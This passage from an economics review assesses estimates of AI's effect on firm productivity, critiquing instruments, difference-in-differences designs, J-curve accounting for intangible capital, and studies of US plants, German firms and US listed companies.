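| Plants, controlling for other data analytics | +9.7 |
| Adding computers and cloud spending | +7.8 |
| Adding size, industry, energy use and multi-plant status | +0.6 |
| Adding management practices, skills, plant type, unions and age | −0.3 |
| Adding capital stock | −1.3 |
| Within firms, 2012 to 2017, controlling for inputs | −1.9 |
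| Plants, with an instrument, controlling for inputs | −58.7 |

In McElheran and colleagues' study, plants that use more AI are larger, and their productivity advantage disappears after controlling for size and industry. The comparison measures TFP only after the last step, which adds a control for capital, and TFP is then 1.33 per cent lower for one standard deviation more AI. This estimate comes from a single least-squares regression that includes labour and capital among its controls but no proxy variable for unobserved productivity. The labour coefficient therefore probably includes part of the effect of unobserved productivity, which could bias the AI estimate in either direction.

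Controlling for many variables can also remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. McElheran and colleagues find that AI leads older plants to give up structured management practices, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor staff, and they think this accounts for about half of those plants' productivity loss. But the plant regressions hold management practices constant, so the AI coefficient should exclude losses that arise this way.

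They expected adopters to be better firms to begin with, which would make the true loss larger than 1.33 per cent. The evidence that adopters start out better is mixed. Yotzov and colleagues found that firms that use AI are more productive, but McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, report that prior productivity does not predict AI use among the 2021 plants. Their result eases the concern that adopters had a head start, but it has no bearing on the parts maker with a new contract.

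The within-firm estimate controls for everything about a firm that did not change between 2012 and 2017. McElheran and colleagues had no AI data for 2012 and assumed that no firm used it then. One standard deviation more AI by 2017 is associated with about 2 per cent lower TFP. Noise in the AI measure probably makes this estimate too small, since noise distorts estimates based on changes more than those based on levels. The effect also varies with the firm's age. The coefficients are +0.079 for AI and −0.031 for AI multiplied by the log of age, so the effect is positive for firms younger than about 13 years, zero at that age, and about −2 per cent at 25, the average age. New management between the two census years could produce the same pattern even if AI had no effect.

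### Where the 44 per cent comes from

McElheran and colleagues take their instrument for AI use from a survey that asked plant managers what kept them from using AI, or from using it sooner. Twelve per cent cited a lack of expertise at the plant, and the instrument treats plants that did not give this answer as more likely to use AI. They argue that most plant managers got the job before AI skills mattered, so a shortage of those skills should have little to do with how well the plant is run, once management practices and the share of graduates are held constant.

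Plants that reported no shortage have an AI index 0.083 standard deviations higher than the others and value added per worker 6.4 log points lower. Dividing the second difference by the first gives an instrumental estimate of about −77 log points, or 54 per cent less value added per worker for each standard deviation increase in the AI index. With capital held constant, the estimate is −59 log points, or 44 per cent lower TFP, with a wide 95 per cent confidence interval of 13 to 65 per cent.

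The instrumental estimate divides by 0.083, which multiplies any error by about 12. If plants with no reported shortage are 1 per cent less productive for a reason unrelated to AI, the estimate is off by 12 points. A direct link of about 5 per cent between shortages and productivity would be enough to produce the whole gap between the least-squares and instrumental estimates of TFP.

Such a link is plausible. The shares of managers who gave each answer (cost 43 per cent, no use for AI 28, expertise 12, employee attitudes 9, regulation 1, no barriers 6) add up to almost 100, which suggests that each manager picked one. If so, about half of the plants with "no lack of expertise" are plants that named cost instead. A plant that cannot afford AI may well be less productive than one whose main worry is finding people to run it. Another 6 per cent of the group said that they faced no barriers because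 they already used AI widely, so their AI use explains their answer rather than the reverse. Their AI index is 0.6 higher than other plants', which alone could account for nearly half of the 0.083.

McElheran and colleagues offer two other reasons why the instrumental estimate is so much larger. The first is noise in the AI index, which shrinks the least-squares estimate but not the instrumental one. But noise cannot explain much of the difference, because it would have to make up about 98 per cent of the variance in the index to shrink a loss of 59 points to 1.3. If it made up half, the true loss would be 2.7 points.

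The other reason is that the instrument measures the effect only on marginal plants, those whose AI use depends on it, which are about 3 per cent of the sample. Plants that stand to gain most from AI adopt it whatever their manager thinks of the local skills. The marginal plants often belong to larger firms but are much less likely to be highly digitalised, so they have poorer data to train AI on and could plausibly do badly at first. For comparison, McElheran and colleagues cite a field experiment in Indian manufacturing in which better management raised TFP by about 60 per cent. Even so, the 44 per cent would apply only to the marginal plants, not to American manufacturing in general.

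McElheran and colleagues ran two checks on the instrument. One replaces it with the answer that AI is "widely or increasingly used" at the plant. Managers who expected large gains might give this answer. This placebo predicts AI use very strongly, but it yields a gain of 6.5 log points in output per worker, with a standard error of 4.4. They conclude that the survey question does not produce losses mechanically. The placebo's confidence interval excludes any loss larger than about 2 per cent, which is also evidence against applying the 44 per cent loss to heavy users. However, heavy users may have been good plants before they used AI.

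The other check uses plants where the instrument, the answer about expertise, should not matter. Workshops that make one-off orders have too little repetition to train an AI system, and single-plant firms are often too small. In both groups the answer does not predict AI use, so if it affects productivity only through AI, it should not predict productivity either. The estimates are small, at −2.1 and −1.1 log points, but their standard errors are about 3. The confidence intervals extend to −8.2 and −6.7 and include the full-sample estimate of −6.4, so the check cannot rule out a direct link large enough to generate the entire result.

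All three designs produce negative estimates, and a modest short-run loss from industrial AI is credible, particularly at older plants. The 44 per cent figure probably comes mostly from dividing by a small number.

Early adopters then grew faster. One standard deviation more AI use in 2017 went with 0.8 per cent more employment growth, 0.5 per cent more revenue growth and 0.3 per cent more growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021. The association with output per worker is nearly 2 per cent for the youngest firms and falls with age. McElheran and colleagues read the fall and rise as a productivity J-curve, and attribute the dip more to the real cost of reorganising than to mismeasurement. But the rise recovers less than a fifth of the 1.9-point loss, and the comparison covers only firms that survived to 2021. In the earlier example, the closure of failed adopters alone created a gain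 of 0.5 points. McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that selection probably still biases their growth estimates upward somewhat.

### Firms that adopt in different years

With yearly data on when each firm adopted AI, a researcher can use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in other firms' productivity from the change in adopters' productivity over the same years. Firms adopt AI in different years, and the usual regression with firm and year fixed effects handles this badly because it also uses earlier adopters as a comparison group for later ones.

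Suppose AI raises every adopter's productivity by 0.5 points in the first year, 0.9 in the second and 1.2 in the third, as in the previous section. One firm adopts in 2020 and another in 2022. From 2021 to 2022, the later adopter gains 0.5 points, while the earlier one gains 0.3 because its effect is still growing. Subtracting the earlier adopter's gain from the later one's gives an estimated effect of 0.2 points, less than half of the true first-year effect. Newer estimators avoid this by comparing new adopters only with firms that have not adopted. In the stacked version, the researcher builds a separate dataset for each adoption year, with its own comparison firms, and pools the datasets.

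*AI and Productivity*, by Acharya, Shao and Xu, uses a stacked design based on the dates when firms installed AI products. Their slides, *AI, Productivity, Innovation* (2026), attribute to AI an 8.87 per cent rise in TFP at adopters and a 0.7 per cent fall at non-adopters. If AI does harm non-adopters, for example because they lose customers, they are a poor comparison group. The difference between the two groups, 9.6 percentage points, would then count the non-adopters' loss as an extra benefit of AI.

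Parallel trends is the main assumption, and researchers usually check it by testing whether adopters and non-adopters followed similar trends before adoption. This test cannot detect shocks that coincide with adoption. If a firm wins a contract and buys AI in the same month, its earlier trend can look normal, and the contract's effect on productivity can be mistaken for AI's.

Even when firms do not choose the treatment, the estimated elasticities can distort its measured effect. *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Production Functions Invariant to Productivity Dynamics* uses difference-in-differences to measure the effect of the 2011 Tōhoku earthquake on Japanese manufacturers. The estimated TFP loss is 1.68 per cent with the Ackerberg procedure and 1.28 per cent with an estimator that needs no law of motion for productivity. The estimates differ because the affected firms changed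 their inputs, and the two sets of elasticities give those inputs different weights.

### Exposure before ChatGPT

Exposure designs combine the occupational measure of AI exposure with the release date of ChatGPT, which no firm outside OpenAI chose. The researcher regresses the change in a firm's productivity after November 2022 on its exposure before that date, comparing firms within the same industry. The regression doesn't use adoption, so firms that adopted AI because they were doing well don't bias the result.

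Using ChatGPT's release as an outside shock does not remove selection if firms choose whether they count as treated. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of US banks, uses this shock but counts a bank as treated if it mentioned generative AI in its regulatory filings after the start of 2023. Each bank chose whether to mention it, so the selection problem remains. Measuring exposure before the release avoids this, but the comparison is valid only if exposed firms would otherwise have followed the same path as other firms. For example, demand for digital services swung sharply after the pandemic, and these swings affected firms with many programmers and analysts more than others.

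Agyekum tested such a design on artificial data before applying for access to confidential Canadian records. The panel covers 20,000 firms in 40 industries from 2015 to 2025, and the true effect of AI is known for each firm. More exposed firms start out more productive. They are also more likely to adopt generative AI, as are firms that had a good 2022. The gain from AI levels off as a firm uses it more.

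Agyekum estimated elasticities of 0.576 for labour and 0.337 for capital from this panel. Both are within two standard errors of the simulation's true values, 0.60 and 0.30, and the two errors nearly cancel. For the adopter in the running example, the TFP gap would be 4.04 points with the estimated elasticities and 4.00 with the true ones. The error in the gap would be larger for firms whose labour and capital diverge more.

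Agyekum is mainly interested in curvature, meaning how much less productivity rises with exposure among highly exposed firms than among the rest. In the simulation, one standard deviation more exposure truly adds 1.85 per cent to labour productivity below the median and 0.43 per cent above it. The estimates were 1.44 and 0.44, so the estimated curvature is about 70 per cent of the true value. Agyekum attributes the shortfall to noise in the exposure measure and the exit of weak firms. Chance explains it at least as well, because the shortfall is only 1.3 standard errors, and the estimate had no average bias when Agyekum repeated the simulation 30 times with 6,000 firms.

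The repeated simulations also exposed a problem with the pre-trend test. Researchers usually cluster standard errors by industry to allow for shocks that firms in an industry share, but with only 40 industries these standard errors are unreliable. The simulated data had no differences in trend before 2023, so the test should have reported one by mistake 5 per cent of the time. It did so in 6 of 30 simulations, or 20 per cent. With so few runs, the true rate could be between 8 and 39 per cent, but it is very unlikely to be 5. Agyekum recommends a wild cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly flips the sign of the regression errors for whole industries at random to see how large a difference chance alone would produce.

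Clustering by firm reduced false positives to 3 in 30, but the test still missed a real difference in 3 runs out of 10 when Agyekum made productivity drift upwards by 0.4 per cent a year for each standard deviation of exposure. The design compares average productivity in 2023–2025 with the average in 2019–2022, and the midpoints of those periods are 3.5 years apart. An undetected drift of that size would therefore add 1.4 per cent, about as much as the whole estimated effect of exposure below the median.

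Converting the exposure effect into an effect per adopter gave a usable estimate only among the least exposed firms. Adoption rose from 32 to 49 per cent between the lowest and second-lowest fifths of firms by exposure, and the estimate was 7.7 per cent per extra adopter, with a standard error of 3.2 points. Between the top two fifths, adoption rose only from 70 to 77 per cent, and the standard error was over 60 points.

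The simulation leaves out several problems that arise with real firms. It has no intangible capital or firm-specific prices, and AI does not change the elasticities or take customers from rivals. To mimic costly reorganisation, Agyekum gave firms that adopted earlier kinds of AI between 2017 and 2021 a 2 per cent dip in the adoption year, but the dip is subtracted directly from productivity and does not come from staff time missing from the accounts. Adopters of generative AI have no dip. Exit depends on a firm's productivity relative to its own normal level and not on its capital, so the bias that Olley and Pakes set out to correct hardly arises. Adoption depends on the 2022 productivity shock, which firms already knew about and which is reflected in the accounts, and not on anything firms expect to happen later, such as the start of a new contract.

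## Dealing with intangible inputs that accounts leave out

Comparing adopters with suitable firms does not isolate AI's contribution if the adopters also built intangible capital, which causes the productivity J-curve. For example, a factory that installs AI planning software has to retrain its planners, clean up years of stock records and decide who may overrule the software.

### A redesign team in the running example

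Suppose the adopter in the running example moves 3 per cent of its staff out of production to redesign work around AI. The accounts show the same headcount and wage bill, but 3 per cent less labour goes into the product. With a labour elasticity of 0.7, value added falls by 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 per cent, and the researcher measures an equal fall in TFP even though the firm is as efficient as before. Wages were 70 per cent of value added before the move, so the team's wages equal 2.1 per cent of that original value added. If the researcher counted the new organisation as output at that cost, she would find no change in TFP.

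Later the firm uses what the team built. Let s be the log of the firm's stock of intangible capital, and add it to the production function:

y = b_l · l + b_k · k + b_s · s + w + e

If b_s is 0.05 and the redesign doubles the stock, s rises by 69 log points and output rises by 0.05 × 69, or about 3.5 log points. A researcher who leaves s out attributes that increase to TFP. This later error comes from omitting an input, whereas the early one comes from omitting output.

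The adopter's measured TFP gap was 3.2 points, but the same accounts are consistent with different true gaps. If the adopter has twice the intangible stock of the similar firm and has finished its redesign, the missing input adds 3.5 points to the measured gap, so the true gap is −0.3 points. If its stock is double but 3 per cent of its staff are still working on the redesign, the two errors partly offset each other and come to 1.4 points, so the true gap is 1.8 points.

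Doubling the stock would also take years. An elasticity of 0.05 means that intangible capital earns about 5 out of every 100 of value added. If such capital has to earn 30 per cent of its cost each year, 20 to replace what goes out of date and 10 as a return, the original stock cost about 17. The team adds 2.1 a year, so doubling the stock would take eight years even if none of its work went out of date. A firm can double its stock sooner if it starts with less intangible capital than it could profitably use, or if AI makes such capital cheaper to build. Beraja and Talamàs (2026) expect AI to make it cheaper, because AI systems can now collect and index knowledge scattered across an organisation.

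### The derivation

In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) model how the two errors combine when a new technology spreads. Output Y depends on capital K, labour L and this year's investment I. More investment lowers this year's output because staff who are installing computers and reorganising around them are not making anything to sell.

Let q be the value to the firm of one dollar's worth of computers once they are installed and working. Managers keep buying computers until q equals the $1 purchase price plus the output the firm loses by installing one more dollar's worth. The firm therefore loses q − 1 dollars of output per dollar of computers, and this loss is its investment in the intangible capital that goes with them. If q is 3, the firm invests $2 in retraining and reorganisation for each dollar it spends on computers.

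Standard growth accounting subtracts labour's share times labour growth and capital's share times capital growth from output growth. It sets capital's share at one minus labour's share. But if doubling capital, labour and investment together doubles output, the three elasticities must add up to one, and the elasticity of investment is negative, at −(q − 1) × I/Y. Capital's true elasticity is then larger than its measured share by (q − 1) × I/Y. Putting the true elasticities into the calculation gives

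true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = (q − 1) × (I/Y) × (growth of I − growth of K)

The growth of I is added because the firm is producing more uncounted intangible capital each year, and the growth of K is subtracted because the firm is also using more of it.

Suppose q is 3 and computer investment is 2 per cent of output. In the early years, investment grows by 25 per cent a year and the computer stock by 10 per cent. Measured TFP growth is then too low by 2 × 0.02 × 15 = 0.6 percentage points a year. Later, investment levels off at 4 per cent of output and grows by 2 per cent a year, while the stock still grows by 8 per cent. Measured growth is then too high by 2 × 0.04 × 6, or about 0.5 percentage points a year. When investment and the stock grow at the same rate, measured growth is correct.

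Brynjolfsson and colleagues inferred q from stock-market valuations and applied the method to American research spending, software and hardware. The effect was largest for software, smaller for hardware and minor for research, which had been growing steadily for decades. Adjusting for the intangibles that go with hardware and software put US TFP 15.9 per cent above the official measure at the end of 2017. An earlier version of the paper put the gap at 11.3 per cent at the end of 2004, so most of the gap had opened by then. That version also found that AI's effect was still small but growing.

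In his essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson argues that productivity can be understated for well over a decade, so slow measured growth is not evidence that AI has no effect. That is true, but it also makes the theory hard to refute, because any disappointing growth figure is consistent with it unless somebody measures the intangible investment.

The formula does not carry over directly to firm panels because it depends on calculating capital's share as a remainder. Firm-level researchers estimate the elasticity instead, and their estimate has its own bias.

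### Why a proxy does not reveal intangible capital

In a Cobb-Douglas model where firms take prices as given, step 1 of a proxy-variable estimator correctly recovers the sum w + b_s · s, even though accounts leave out s. A firm with better routines gets more from its staff and machines, so it orders more materials, just as a more productive firm does, and the size of the order depends only on that sum.

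The problem arises in step 3, where the researcher predicts this year's productivity from last year's. Suppose two firms were both 5 points ahead of the average last year, the first because of a good run and the second because of better routines. If 80 per cent of the first firm's lead persists and 95 per cent of the second's, they should now be 4 and 4.75 points ahead. The estimator applies one law of motion to both firms, so it predicts a lead between the two, perhaps 4.4 points. About 0.35 points of the second firm's lead are then counted in u, the productivity surprise, even though its managers expected them. If the managers bought machines because of that expected lead, capital is correlated with u and the estimated elasticities are wrong.

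Intangible capital can also distort the materials proxy, as AI forecasting tools and marketing campaigns can. The investment proxy fails even in the simple case, because routines and periods of high productivity last for different lengths of time and give managers different reasons to buy equipment.

The likely direction of the bias changes over the life of the project.

| Estimate | While the firm is building | Once the asset is in use |
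|---|---|---|
| Labour elasticity | Too low | Too high |
| Capital elasticity | Too low | Too high |
| Effect of AI on TFP | Too low | Too high |

While a firm is building new routines, its recorded labour includes a team that makes nothing to sell, and its new machines arrive just as output dips, so the estimated elasticities of labour and capital are too low. Once the routines work, output rises at firms that hired and invested the year before, and the elasticities pick up part of that rise. The AI coefficient is also too low at first and too high later, because the adopters are the firms building the routines. In a sample of firms at different stages, these errors partly cancel, and researchers cannot know in advance whether the remaining bias is upward or downward.

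In the running example, the direct effect of leaving out intangibles matters much more than the errors in the elasticities. Leaving out a doubled intangible stock adds 3.5 points to the adopter's gap. If the capital elasticity is 0.05 too high and the labour elasticity 0.02 too high, the gap shrinks by 0.05 × 4 + 0.02 × 8, or about 0.4 points.

Including AI in the law of motion, as recommended earlier, helps with the elasticities to the extent that AI use tracks investment in intangible capital, but the AI coefficient then includes the return on that capital. Doraszelski and Li point out that a law of motion can easily accommodate a driver of productivity only if the researcher observes it. The researcher could add a second proxy, but *A System Approach to Structural Identification of Production Functions with Multi-Dimensional Productivity* shows that inferring two unobserved productivity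 terms with the standard approach uses up all the past inputs that could have served as instruments. She would then need an outside source of variation for labour and materials.

Doraszelski and Li's estimator, which uses unexpected changes in the price of a firm's inputs, allows for a second unobserved state, which could be intangible capital. This solves only part of the problem. The estimator identifies the elasticity of the variable input, but capital is one of the controls, so estimating its elasticity requires assuming a particular form for the production function. The method also does not estimate the law of motion, where the effect of AI would show up. It would fail for a firm that uses AI to bargain with suppliers, because the price the firm pays would then depend on its intangible capital.

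### Putting a number on the missing stock

If the accounts leave out an input, the researcher can try to reconstruct it. The most common way is to treat part of a firm's overhead and all of its research spending as investment. Peters and Taylor (2017), in *Intangible Capital and the Investment-q Relation*, count 30 per cent of selling, general and administrative expenses as investment in organisation capital, and write off 20 per cent of the stock each year:

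stock this year = 0.8 × stock last year + 0.3 × overhead this year

The researcher should then add the intangible stock to the production function, to account for the missing input, and add the year's intangible investment back to value added, to account for the missing output. Many studies make only the first correction and still find that TFP dips while firms are building the stock.

The formula's weak point is that it counts a fixed 30 per cent of overhead as investment. Suppose the adopter's overhead is 20 out of every 100 of value added, so the formula counts 6 as investment, and the work of a redesign team raises the true figure to 8.1. If the team comes from the firm's offices, its pay was already in overhead and the formula still counts 6. If the team comes from the factory floor and its pay moves into overhead, the formula counts 6.6. The formula therefore misses between 70 and 100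 per cent of the extra investment that sets adopters apart from other firms. Research spending is easier to capitalise because firms report it on its own line, but they rarely book a reorganisation as research.

Market value is a second source. If a firm's shares and debt are worth 160 and its buildings and equipment would cost 100 to replace, investors apparently think it owns another 60 that the accounts don't show. This estimate covers every kind of intangible, including those nobody thought to record, but it also includes monopoly profits and investors' optimism. If the firm's market value falls by 20 per cent to 128, its estimated intangibles drop from 60 to 28, even if its knowledge hasn't changed.

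Inferring a firm's intangible stock from its market value is less reliable with AI, because share prices rise when investors expect a firm to gain from it. The researcher would record a large intangible stock before the firm had built one, subtract its supposed return from output and understate the gain from AI. The version that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use scales intangibles to a firm's investment in computers, so a firm that reorganises around rented AI appears to have built none.

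A few researchers measure the intangible asset itself. Cai, Prat and Yu (2026), in *Measuring Organizational Capital*, constructed a measure that changes slowly and is associated with better firm performance and with the influence of top managers. One would expect a capital stock to change slowly, but slow change makes comparisons of a firm with its own past especially vulnerable to noise.

Even with a perfect measure of organisation capital, its effect would be hard to separate from that of AI use if the two rise together, as they would if AI helps firms build organisation capital faster. With a correlation of 0.9 between them, the standard error on each coefficient is about 2.3 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. The regression might show clearly that the two together raise output but leave each one's contribution very uncertain.

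### AI staff who build organisation capital

*Canaries in the Gold Mine*, by Babina and colleagues, is the most direct attempt so far to connect AI, organisation capital and productivity. It covers US public firms and measures AI investment by the growth in the share of a firm's workers with AI skills. Long (2026) summarises the main estimates in *Fact of the Week* for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Between 2018 and 2024, firms where that share grew by one standard deviation more had TFP growth 7.5 percentage points higher, a little over one point a year, and growth in sales per worker 6.2 points higher. Babina and colleagues found no such link in the previous decade.

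They also classified jobs by whether the job description involves building organisation capital. An engineer who turns an insurer's unwritten rules for settling claims into a system others can use would qualify, but a clerk who settles claims with that system would not. They found that 58 per cent of AI jobs build organisation capital, compared with 31 per cent of other jobs. The share rose from about half of AI jobs in 2010 to nearly two-thirds in 2024, while it stayed at around a third of other jobs. According to Babina, the productivity gains are concentrated in the AI jobs that build organisation capital and are especially strong at firms that began with less of it.

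We would expect that last result from the production function that includes s. The same redesign team might double a small stock but add only a fifth to a large one, which at an elasticity of 0.05 would raise output by 3.5% and 0.9% respectively. Another possible explanation is that firms that started with little organisation capital were badly run and due for improvement.

Counting the people in jobs that build organisation capital does not give the value of the stock. If 31 per cent of ordinary staff spent all their time on investment, around a fifth of value added would be missing from the accounts, but presumably most of them do some of this work alongside their regular duties. AI staff were only about 0.2 per cent of workers in Wang and colleagues' data, and at that share more than 99 per cent of the jobs that build organisation capital are not AI jobs. So either each AI job builds far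 more organisation capital than an ordinary one, or firms that hire AI staff are also reorganising in other ways.

At a return of 30 per cent a year, uncounted work by the AI staff would explain only about a quarter of the 7.5 points. Suppose that one standard deviation is a full percentage point of the workforce, which is generous, that firms hire these people steadily over the six years, and that they earn three times the average wage. By 2024 their pay is 3 per cent of the wage bill, or 2.1 per cent of value added, and the firm has spent about 6 per cent of one year's value added on them. If all of this spending built intangible capital that did not wear out, a 30 per cent return would add 1.9 points to measured TFP. The rest of the 7.5 points must have some other explanation. Other employees may have done much of the redesign, the return may be far higher than 30 per cent, as it could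 be for firms that had neglected their organisation for years, or the firms that hired AI staff may have been about to do well anyway.

Babina and colleagues checked several versions of that last explanation. According to Long, acquisitions, offshoring, earlier productivity trends, and industry and pandemic shocks do not explain the result, which also holds with other measures of AI and productivity. These checks make slow-moving differences between firms a less likely explanation, but they are less useful for ruling out a coincidence like the parts maker's new contract.

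Because the TFP figure measures revenue productivity, part of the gain may come from higher prices. TFP also rose more than sales per worker, which is odd at first sight. If both figures use the same measure of output, other inputs per worker must have grown more slowly at firms that hired AI staff than at other firms. With value added as output and a capital elasticity of 0.3, capital per worker would have grown about 4 per cent less, so capital deepening could not explain the gain. If instead only TFP is based on value added, and bought-in inputs are half of sales, the 7.5 points are equivalent to roughly 3.8 in terms of sales. Purchases per worker would then have grown about 5 per cent more, perhaps because these firms outsourced work or paid for cloud computing, and part of the growth in sales per worker would simply reflect those purchases.

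The gains came after a decade with no visible effect, which is consistent with a productivity J-curve but equally consistent with AI having become more useful. Comparing firms that built up AI staff early and then stopped with firms that began in 2018 would help tell these explanations apart, because only the early group should be getting returns on old investments without making new ones.

### Is the early dip real?

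Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the early dip in measured productivity as an accounting failure. McElheran and colleagues, a group that also includes Brynjolfsson, attribute the dip at US plants to costly adjustment, citing more unfinished goods, robot purchases and reductions in labour. The two explanations overlap, because in the derivation above the output a firm loses while installing computers is itself an adjustment cost. Disruption on the factory floor therefore does not show that the accounts are right. The disagreement is about whether the firm gained an asset in return for the lost output. Time spent retraining planners creates one, but a production line that stands idle because the new software ordered the wrong parts may create none, beyond what staff presumably learn from it.

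We can check this roughly against the plants' later growth. If early adopters' 1.9-point TFP loss in 2017 was entirely uncounted investment, and they kept investing at that rate until 2021, the stock they built would have added about 1.7 points to measured productivity by 2021, assuming the same 20 per cent depreciation and 30 per cent gross return as before. If they had then stopped investing, they would also have regained the 1.9 points. Their output per worker grew by only 0.3 points more than other firms'. Some of the return may come later, and noise in the AI measure hides part of it, but much of the loss seems to have been a real cost with a poor return, at least for industrial AI in its early years.

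Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used 300 million records of coding activity, task tickets and calendar events from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding became more productive, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output. Code review limited the gains from AI agents, because reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. The extra hours spent checking code leave no lasting asset, so they really do lower productivity, and a correction for intangibles should not remove their effect. A team that spent the same hours writing permanent review rules would be investing in an intangible asset, but the annual accounts would not show the difference.

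Records of how staff spent their time could settle much of the dispute over whether a fall in measured TFP reflects uncounted investment or disruption. A researcher could use them to take the hours spent on redesign out of the labour input and recalculate TFP. If 3 per cent of staff time went into redesign, measured TFP fell by 5 points and labour's output elasticity is 0.7, uncounted investment explains 2.1 points. The remaining 2.9 come from disruption or something unrelated to AI. Invoices from consultants who install AI systems would give the cost of part of the investment without anyone logging hours.

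Physical measures such as units per production hour, scrap and unfinished stock help show whether the dip is purely an accounting matter. If it is, the staff still in production should make as much per hour as before. Unfinished goods count as output in value added that includes changes in inventories, but not in sales, so a growing stock of them will look like a loss of productivity in a study that uses sales.

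None of this shows whether the redesign worked. A firm can spend 3 per cent of its staff time on a reorganisation that it abandons a year later, and adding that time to output at cost would overstate what the firm produced. The researcher would need to follow the same firms for several years after the project ends, including those that gave up on it. The cheapest improvement would be for business surveys that already ask about AI use to also ask how many staff hours the firm spent introducing it that year and whether the firm still uses the result.

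## Judging the published firm-level estimates

Published estimates of AI's effect on firm productivity range from a 44 per cent loss to more than a tripling. Few researchers can follow every step described so far, usually because they lack the data. Seven questions help a reader see how a particular estimate was produced.

1. How did the researchers decide which firms use AI? Survey answers, installed software and AI staff pick out different firms.
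2. Does output mean sales, value added or physical quantity? The same gain is a larger percentage of value added than of sales, and both rise when a firm puts up its prices.
3. Do the elasticities come from least squares, cost shares or a proxy-variable estimator?
4. Does AI enter the production function, the law of motion or a later regression on finished TFP figures?
5. What do the researchers do about the reasons firms had for adopting AI?
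6. Do they count the staff time and other intangible investment that adoption took?
7. Which years do the data cover, and how long had the adopters used AI by then?

Three studies with very different data show how much the estimates vary. Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and firm-level productivity*, compared German firms that did and did not use AI in 2018. Acharya and colleagues followed American companies before and after they installed AI software. Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, studied small sellers on a Chinese e-commerce platform. Estimates in the table are in log points unless marked, with standard errors in brackets.

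| | Czarnitzki and colleagues | Acharya and colleagues | Barwick and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 5,851, of which 409 use AI | 2,600 listed firms with patents, of which 518 adopt AI | Sellers with under RMB 5 million (about $700,000) in annual sales |
| AI measure | Survey answer | First AI product installed at any site | The platform's usage logs |
| Output | Sales, with value added as a check | Value added | Monthly sales |
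| Elasticities | Least squares | Wooldridge's proxy estimator | No production function |
| Where AI enters | Production function | Regression on finished TFP | Regression on sales |
| Reasons for adopting | Controls, instruments, one-year changes | Stacked difference-in-differences, instrument | Matched difference-in-differences, instrument |
| Intangibles | Control for software spending | Not counted in TFP | Not counted |
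| Years | 2017–2018 | 2011–2021 | October 2023 to July 2025 |
| Main estimate | +5.7 (2.9) | +8.2 (1.7) to +9.3 (2.0) | +51.6 per cent |

None of the three studies includes AI in the law of motion for productivity, and only Acharya and colleagues use a proxy estimator. Czarnitzki and colleagues explain that they could not, because they had AI data for only one year.

### German firms in 2018

In the German innovation survey, firms reported whether they used any of four AI methods, such as image recognition or machine learning, in any of five areas of the business. Czarnitzki and colleagues counted a firm as an AI user if it used at least one method in at least one area. They regressed log sales on labour, capital, bought-in inputs and an indicator for AI use. AI users sold 13.9 log points more with the same inputs. Adding controls for age, research, new technology, software spending and industry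 reduced the gap to 5.7 log points.

This regression uses one production function for all firms, from mining companies to consultancies, and it probably fits AI users badly. Their bought-in inputs are about 29 per cent of sales, against 45 per cent at other firms. When Czarnitzki and colleagues reweighted the non-users to resemble the users, the labour elasticity rose from 0.59 to 0.71 and the elasticity of bought-in inputs fell from 0.37 to 0.30. Because AI users are much larger (245 employees on average, against 84), applying this change in elasticities to the difference in average inputs between the two groups amounts to roughly 7 log points, more than the whole estimated effect.

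More productive firms may be more likely to adopt AI. To deal with this, Czarnitzki and colleagues used three instruments: the number of AI adopters in the firm's industry, the firm's past innovation spending per employee, and whether internal resistance had hindered its innovation projects. The estimate rose to 123 log points, with a standard error of 29. Taken literally, this estimate means that a firm using AI sells 3.4 times as much as a firm with the same inputs that doesn't. They themselves call these estimates somewhat high.

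Innovation spending is a doubtful instrument because it can raise productivity without any AI. In the data, an extra €10,000 of it per employee is associated with a 3.3-percentage-point higher chance of using AI. If the same €10,000 also raised sales by 4 per cent through better products, using this instrument alone would give an estimated AI effect of about 0.04 / 0.033 = 1.2, or 120 log points, even if AI had no effect. The estimates control for whether a firm does continuous research and has bought new technology, but not for how much it spent.

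The resistance instrument should predict lower AI adoption, but firms that reported resistance were 3.5 percentage points more likely to use AI. Presumably only firms that try to innovate run into resistance, in which case the variable mostly identifies innovative firms.

Their comparison of changes between 2017 and 2018 is more informative. AI users' sales grew 1.2 points faster than expected from their inputs, with a standard error of 0.7. The elasticities in this regression add up to only 0.57, which is far too low and typical of noisy one-year changes. This hardly affects the AI estimate because the differences in input growth mostly cancel. Relative to other firms, AI users' staff grew 2.7 points faster and their capital 1.6 points faster, but their bought-in inputs grew 2.8 points more slowly. Using the cross-section elasticities would give an AI effect of about 1.0.

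At 1.2 points a year, an AI user would build up a 5.7-point lead in just under five years. This is possible, since some of these firms had adopted AI early in the decade. The instrumental estimates are much less consistent with each other. At the estimated 6.2 points a year, the estimated lead of 123 points would take about 20 years to build up.

### American firms that install AI software

Acharya and colleagues count a firm as an adopter from the first year that an AI product, such as TensorFlow or Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning, appears at any of its sites. The earliest adopters started in 2016 and the data end in 2021, so the study covers prediction tools, not chatbots. The average estimate of 8.5 log points (8.87 per cent) includes a 0.7-point fall at other firms, so adopters themselves gained about 8 points.

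Leaving AI out of the law of motion can distort the elasticities, but here the resulting error is small. Adopters' labour grew by at most 2.9 points more than other firms', and their capital by at most 0.7. If the elasticities were too high by as much as De Loecker found for exporting (0.084 for labour and 0.09 for capital), the estimate would be too low by 0.084 × 2.9 + 0.09 × 0.7, or about 0.3 points. Even at the upper ends of the confidence intervals for labour and capital, the error would be about 1 point. The paper also reports that the result holds with the Ackerberg correction.

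It is harder to believe that the software caused the gain. A large company counts as an adopter once a single site installs one product. If that site produced a tenth of the company's value added and nothing changed elsewhere, it would have to become nearly 90 per cent more productive to raise the company's TFP by 8.87 per cent. Acharya and colleagues think that AI works through innovation, but they find that adopters start to file more patents than other firms only two years after adoption, and a new patent usually takes more time to affect sales. For firms that adopted in 2018 or 2019, the data end before much of this could have happened.

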